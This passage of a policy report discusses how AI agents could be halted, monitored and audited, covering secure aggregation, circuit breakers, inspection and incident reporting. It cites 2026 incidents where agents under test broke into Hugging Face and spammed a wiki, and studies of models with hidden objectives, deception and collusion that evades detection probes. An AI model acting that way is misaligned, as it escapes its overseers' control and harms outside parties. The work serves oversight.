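A limit on edits would have stopped the posting on the German wiki. The break-in at Hugging Face offered no comparable number to limit, because a count of weak security signals would also have risen in any harmless week with many failed logins.

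Even within finance, a trigger can be hard to choose, as with bank deposits. Barr warned that agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and move their users' money automatically, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to respond. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives technical hurdles and customers' inertia as reasons not to expect this soon. A bank facing such a run could pause withdrawals once they passed a limit, but a mistaken pause would leave people unable to pay rent and might start the panic it was meant to prevent. Agents that knew the limit would also have a reason to withdraw before withdrawals reached it, just as traders may sell ahead of a halt.

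### Who may halt, and at what cost?

Several parties can already stop an agent, but none has the reach of an exchange. A website's owner can block the agent only from that site. The company that runs the agent can shut it down completely. The company that supplies the model can cut off every agent built on it, including millions doing nothing wrong. A government could order any of them to act, but an order takes time, and the companies may be in different countries.

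A mistake does more harm when the party making it has more reach, so that party needs stronger evidence. Suppose a halt would prevent a $10 million loss, and stopping a harmless agent for an hour costs its user $5.

| Who halts | Agents stopped | Cost if nothing was wrong | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One website | 1,000 | $5,000 | 0.05% |
| A model supplier | 1 million | $5 million | 33% |

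The last column comes from the earlier rule that acting is worthwhile when p > c / (c + L). The website can act on a faint suspicion, while the supplier has to be fairly sure. The website also usually has the evidence, but blocking the agents there may only send them to another site.

Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause harm. The agent might have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel, or moved half of a company's files to a new server. A safer design would block new steps but let the agent finish or undo the current one, though a malicious agent could use the extra time to do more harm.

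The power to halt needs a limit as well, because whoever holds it could use it against a competitor or a critic. Exchanges limit theirs by publishing most of their thresholds in advance and ending each pause after a fixed time. The same rules could apply to agents where a suitable numerical threshold exists. Where there is none, somebody has to use judgement, and later review by an independent body would be the main protection against abuse.

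### Measuring how alike agents are from a single total

An investment company can't tell on its own whether its clients' agents are selling at the same time as everyone else's, and no company wants to show competitors its clients' trades. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) shows how companies could find out from a single total.

Suppose each of N agents reports its net trade for the day, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Call the total S. When S is squared, it contains N squares, which average 1 each, and N(N − 1) products of two different agents' trades, which average ρ, the mean correlation between agents. So

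average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

With 1,000 independent agents, S² averages 1,000. If the mean correlation is 0.3, it averages 300,700, because the agents' trades add up instead of cancelling. Dividing N² by this average gives the effective number of independent decision-makers, which falls from 1,000 to 3.3. The monitor needs only one total per day, collected over many days.

The companies can use a method called secure aggregation to compute the total without revealing their own shares of it. In a simple version, two companies agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. Each report then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the reports are summed. Adding a little noise to the published total keeps anyone from working out whether a particular client took part, a guarantee called differential privacy.

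The noise matters less as the number of clients grows, because correlated trades add up while the noise stays the same size. At the strictest privacy setting in Kohli's simulations, the typical error in the effective number was 0.2 per cent with 100,000 clients and 0.002 per cent with 10 million.

A total cannot show whether agents act alike because of shared news, a shared model or a secret agreement. The companies must also report honestly, and the secrecy that protects them makes a false report harder to spot. Kohli's privacy analysis assumes that the companies run the protocol correctly.

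### A simulated market of AI-managed portfolios

Kohli built the method into a simulation of agents that manage portfolios of 20 large US shares. Each simulated day has four steps:

1. Agents form views on the shares. In the basic version, 40 per cent of the variation in these views comes from the individual client. The rest comes from the AI model, and almost half of that is common to all models.
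2. Some agents update their target portfolios. More do so after a large market move, because that is when clients talk to them.
3. Every agent runs an automatic risk check. Half of the agents have a rule to sell when volatility exceeds a target, and 30 per cent have a rule to halve their holdings once the client has lost 15 per cent from the peak.
4. The agents trade. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices enter the next day's risk check.

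The underlying returns come from real share prices between 1990 and 2022. The main result is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, a level exceeded in only 1 per cent of cases. The fall was 0.62 per cent when agents held 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they held 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they held 15 per cent. It was roughly one and a half to two times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month.

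A monitor that watched only volatility would have detected almost no change, because yearly volatility was 19.5 per cent without agents and 19.7 per cent when agents held 15 per cent of the market.

Replacing one dominant AI company with ten equal ones changed these market-wide falls by 0.2 per cent, well within the margin of error. Agents with the same opinion mostly sell one share to buy another, whereas risk checks make them sell everything at once. Giving clients different risk-check settings cut the worst falls by 52 per cent.

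This qualifies Barr's worry about reliance on a few models but does not remove it. When Kohli fed false information to a single company's model, the market fell 1.05 per cent if that company served about 80 per cent of the agents, and 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten companies serving equal numbers of agents. Similar opinions also led to crowding in individual shares.

### An index of fragility

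The same private totals can feed an index of how dangerous the agents' trading could become:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, q is how much the agents' combined net trading varies from day to day (as a share of normal volume), and Y measures how strongly trading moves prices. The feedback term κ is the size of the further move that agents cause by reacting to a price move, as a share of that move. If κ is 0.5, a 1 per cent fall leads to another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25, and so on, until prices have fallen 2 per cent in total.

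If σ is 1.2 per cent, q is 4 per cent, Y is 1 and κ is 0, the index is 10,000 × 0.012 × 0.2 = 24. If the agents' trading varies four times as much, the index doubles to 48.

Kohli tested the index by simulating 240 markets with randomly chosen features, calculating the index from the first two and a half years of each, and using it to predict the worst agent-driven falls in the next two and a half. In the 80 markets held back for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in those falls, measured on a logarithmic scale. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and the concentration of AI companies explained nothing. The test of VPIN on futures contracts did not hold back data in this way.

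But all 240 markets came from the simulation used to develop the formula, so the test does not show that the index would work in a real market. Predictions were off by an average of 0.39 percentage points, compared with a typical fall of 0.87 per cent. Leaving out the feedback term made no difference to the forecasts, because feedback was weak in nearly all the simulated markets. The index also needs a long record and describes a lasting condition. A supervisor could use it to decide how strict other safeguards should be, but it would not give a warning on the day of a crash.

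### A breaker that counts agents' trades

Kohli's circuit breaker responds to the agents' combined trading volume instead of the price. In the standard version, once that volume exceeds 20 per cent of normal daily volume, the breaker caps it at 10 per cent. Other investors can continue to trade.

| Trigger and cap (share of normal volume) | Reduction in worst agent-driven falls | Days on which it acts |
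|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 59% | 54.4% |
| 20% and 10% | 35% | 14.6% |
| 30% and 15% | 27% | 10.2% |
| 20% and 10%, with slower trading and varied risk settings | 63% | 0.7% |

The standard breaker alone would act on about 37 trading days a year. If agents also spread their trades over five days and used varied risk settings, it would act on about two days a year, and the worst falls would shrink by more than with the breaker alone. Making agents less alike can therefore reduce interruptions without increasing the danger. Clients' risk-adjusted returns did not measurably fall.

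The private version of the breaker uses the noisy total. With at least a million clients, it worked as well as a breaker that knew the exact figure, and both cut the worst falls by about 41 per cent in the runs Kohli used for this comparison. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy, noise triggered it on about 59 extra days a year, and it cut the worst falls by only 24 per cent.

The simulation moves one day at a time, so it cannot show whether such a breaker would stop a crash that lasts five minutes. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and it includes no professional traders trying to profit from the agents' predictable sales. Data on how much real agents trade do not yet exist on a useful scale. Platforms would also have to know which orders came from agents, which again depends on some form of identity.

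Kohli tested secure totals only on trades, but they might be useful outside finance too. If a hundred shops each see a signal too faint to act on, they could add up their CUSUM scores in the same way, without showing one another their logs.

### When a regulator asked for the source code

A regulator could also demand to see the programs themselves. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required many trading firms to keep their source code in a repository. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected that code without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can contest.

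Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that the government might leak it or lose it to hackers. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became its chairman, argued that the rule would deprive firms of a basic legal protection. A year later the CFTC offered a compromise that would require its staff to get either a subpoena or a special order approved by the commissioners, but the critics were not satisfied. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and turned to general principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading.

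Reading the code would not always have revealed the problem. An inspector who read only Knight Capital's new software in 2012 would have missed the old function on the eighth server. Reading the code would have helped more with Navinder Sarao, whose program moved his orders away from any price someone might accept.

An AI agent is harder to inspect than a trading program. The software around the model is readable, but the model consists of billions of numbers, so an inspector has to run experiments on it.

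### What inspectors gain from looking inside

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits need inside access, because an auditor who can only ask questions may never ask the one that reveals a fault. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause trouble, examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it briefly to check for hidden abilities. Documents about its training and earlier tests also help. To protect secrets, the auditor could work on the company's premises or send tests to a system that returns only the results.

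*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, gave some support to this view. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But the successful teams could search the training data for clues, so the result does not show how much the weights alone contributed.

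Detectors that read a model's internal activity can be very accurate on familiar problems, but they can still miss new kinds of danger. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in 2025 by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, one such detector caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, the internal detector in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* caught less than half that share of attempts at collusion, though on different models and tasks. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* found that internal detectors worked much better on scenarios like those used to build them than on unfamiliar ones.

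Inspecting one company's agents also reveals little about how they will behave when they interact with another company's agents. In a case like the two booksellers', an inspector would have to obtain both programs and run them together.

Inspection is most useful once an outside alarm has shown where to look. In six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research established why the agents had gathered at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own records. But they arrived after the damage, and for inspectors to arrive in time, the terms of access would have to be set beforehand, including who may see what and who is liable if a secret leaks.

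### Duties to report

Laws now oblige some AI companies to report serious incidents. The deadlines vary.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| The EU's voluntary code of practice for those models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
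| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | 72 hours |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers deception by a model that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the duty applied. The EU's definition fits the case better because it includes serious harm to property.

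Neither definition clearly covers the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, when the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. But a report would have been most useful then, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. A similar reporting duty for AI would have to describe early signs, such as agents using a channel their operator did not intend, and it would produce many reports of activity that turned out to be harmless.

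Reports also help other potential victims only if those victims can read them. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries. This protects companies' secrets and may encourage candour, but an annual summary would come too late to help a wiki's owner recognise agents that are active this week. If website owners received a short technical notice within days, with no company named, they could search their logs while the agents were still active, and most of the secrecy would remain.

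California also has to give members of the public a channel for reporting incidents. The wiki's moderator could have used one if he had realised that the spam came from AI agents.

### Which additions could act in time?

| Addition | Effect on delay | Effect on false alarms | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and shared logs | Faster contact with whoever can stop the agents | Fewer, since copies of one model no longer look like separate evidence | Large |
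| Power to halt | Faster action, but no faster detection | None, but each one costs more | Small |
| Secure totals | Earlier detection of faint signals spread over many companies | Fewer with many clients, more with few | Moderate |
| Confidential inspection | Usually too slow, unless arranged in advance | Can rule out innocent causes | Large |
| Incident reports | None for the first victim, possibly days for the next | May add some | Large |

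Of these additions, only secure totals could make the first alarm come earlier. The power to halt agents is of little use without them or some other early signal, because an exchange-style trigger trips only after damage occurs. Secure totals and the power to halt both depend on identifiers, because a company cannot count or stop agents that it cannot tell from people.

In the 2026 incidents, an agreed contact for outsiders and a duty to respond to them might have helped more than any new detector, because OpenAI's staff already had enough information in June to stop the test. An outsider's complaint would have given them a second reason to stop it, if someone had been obliged to answer.
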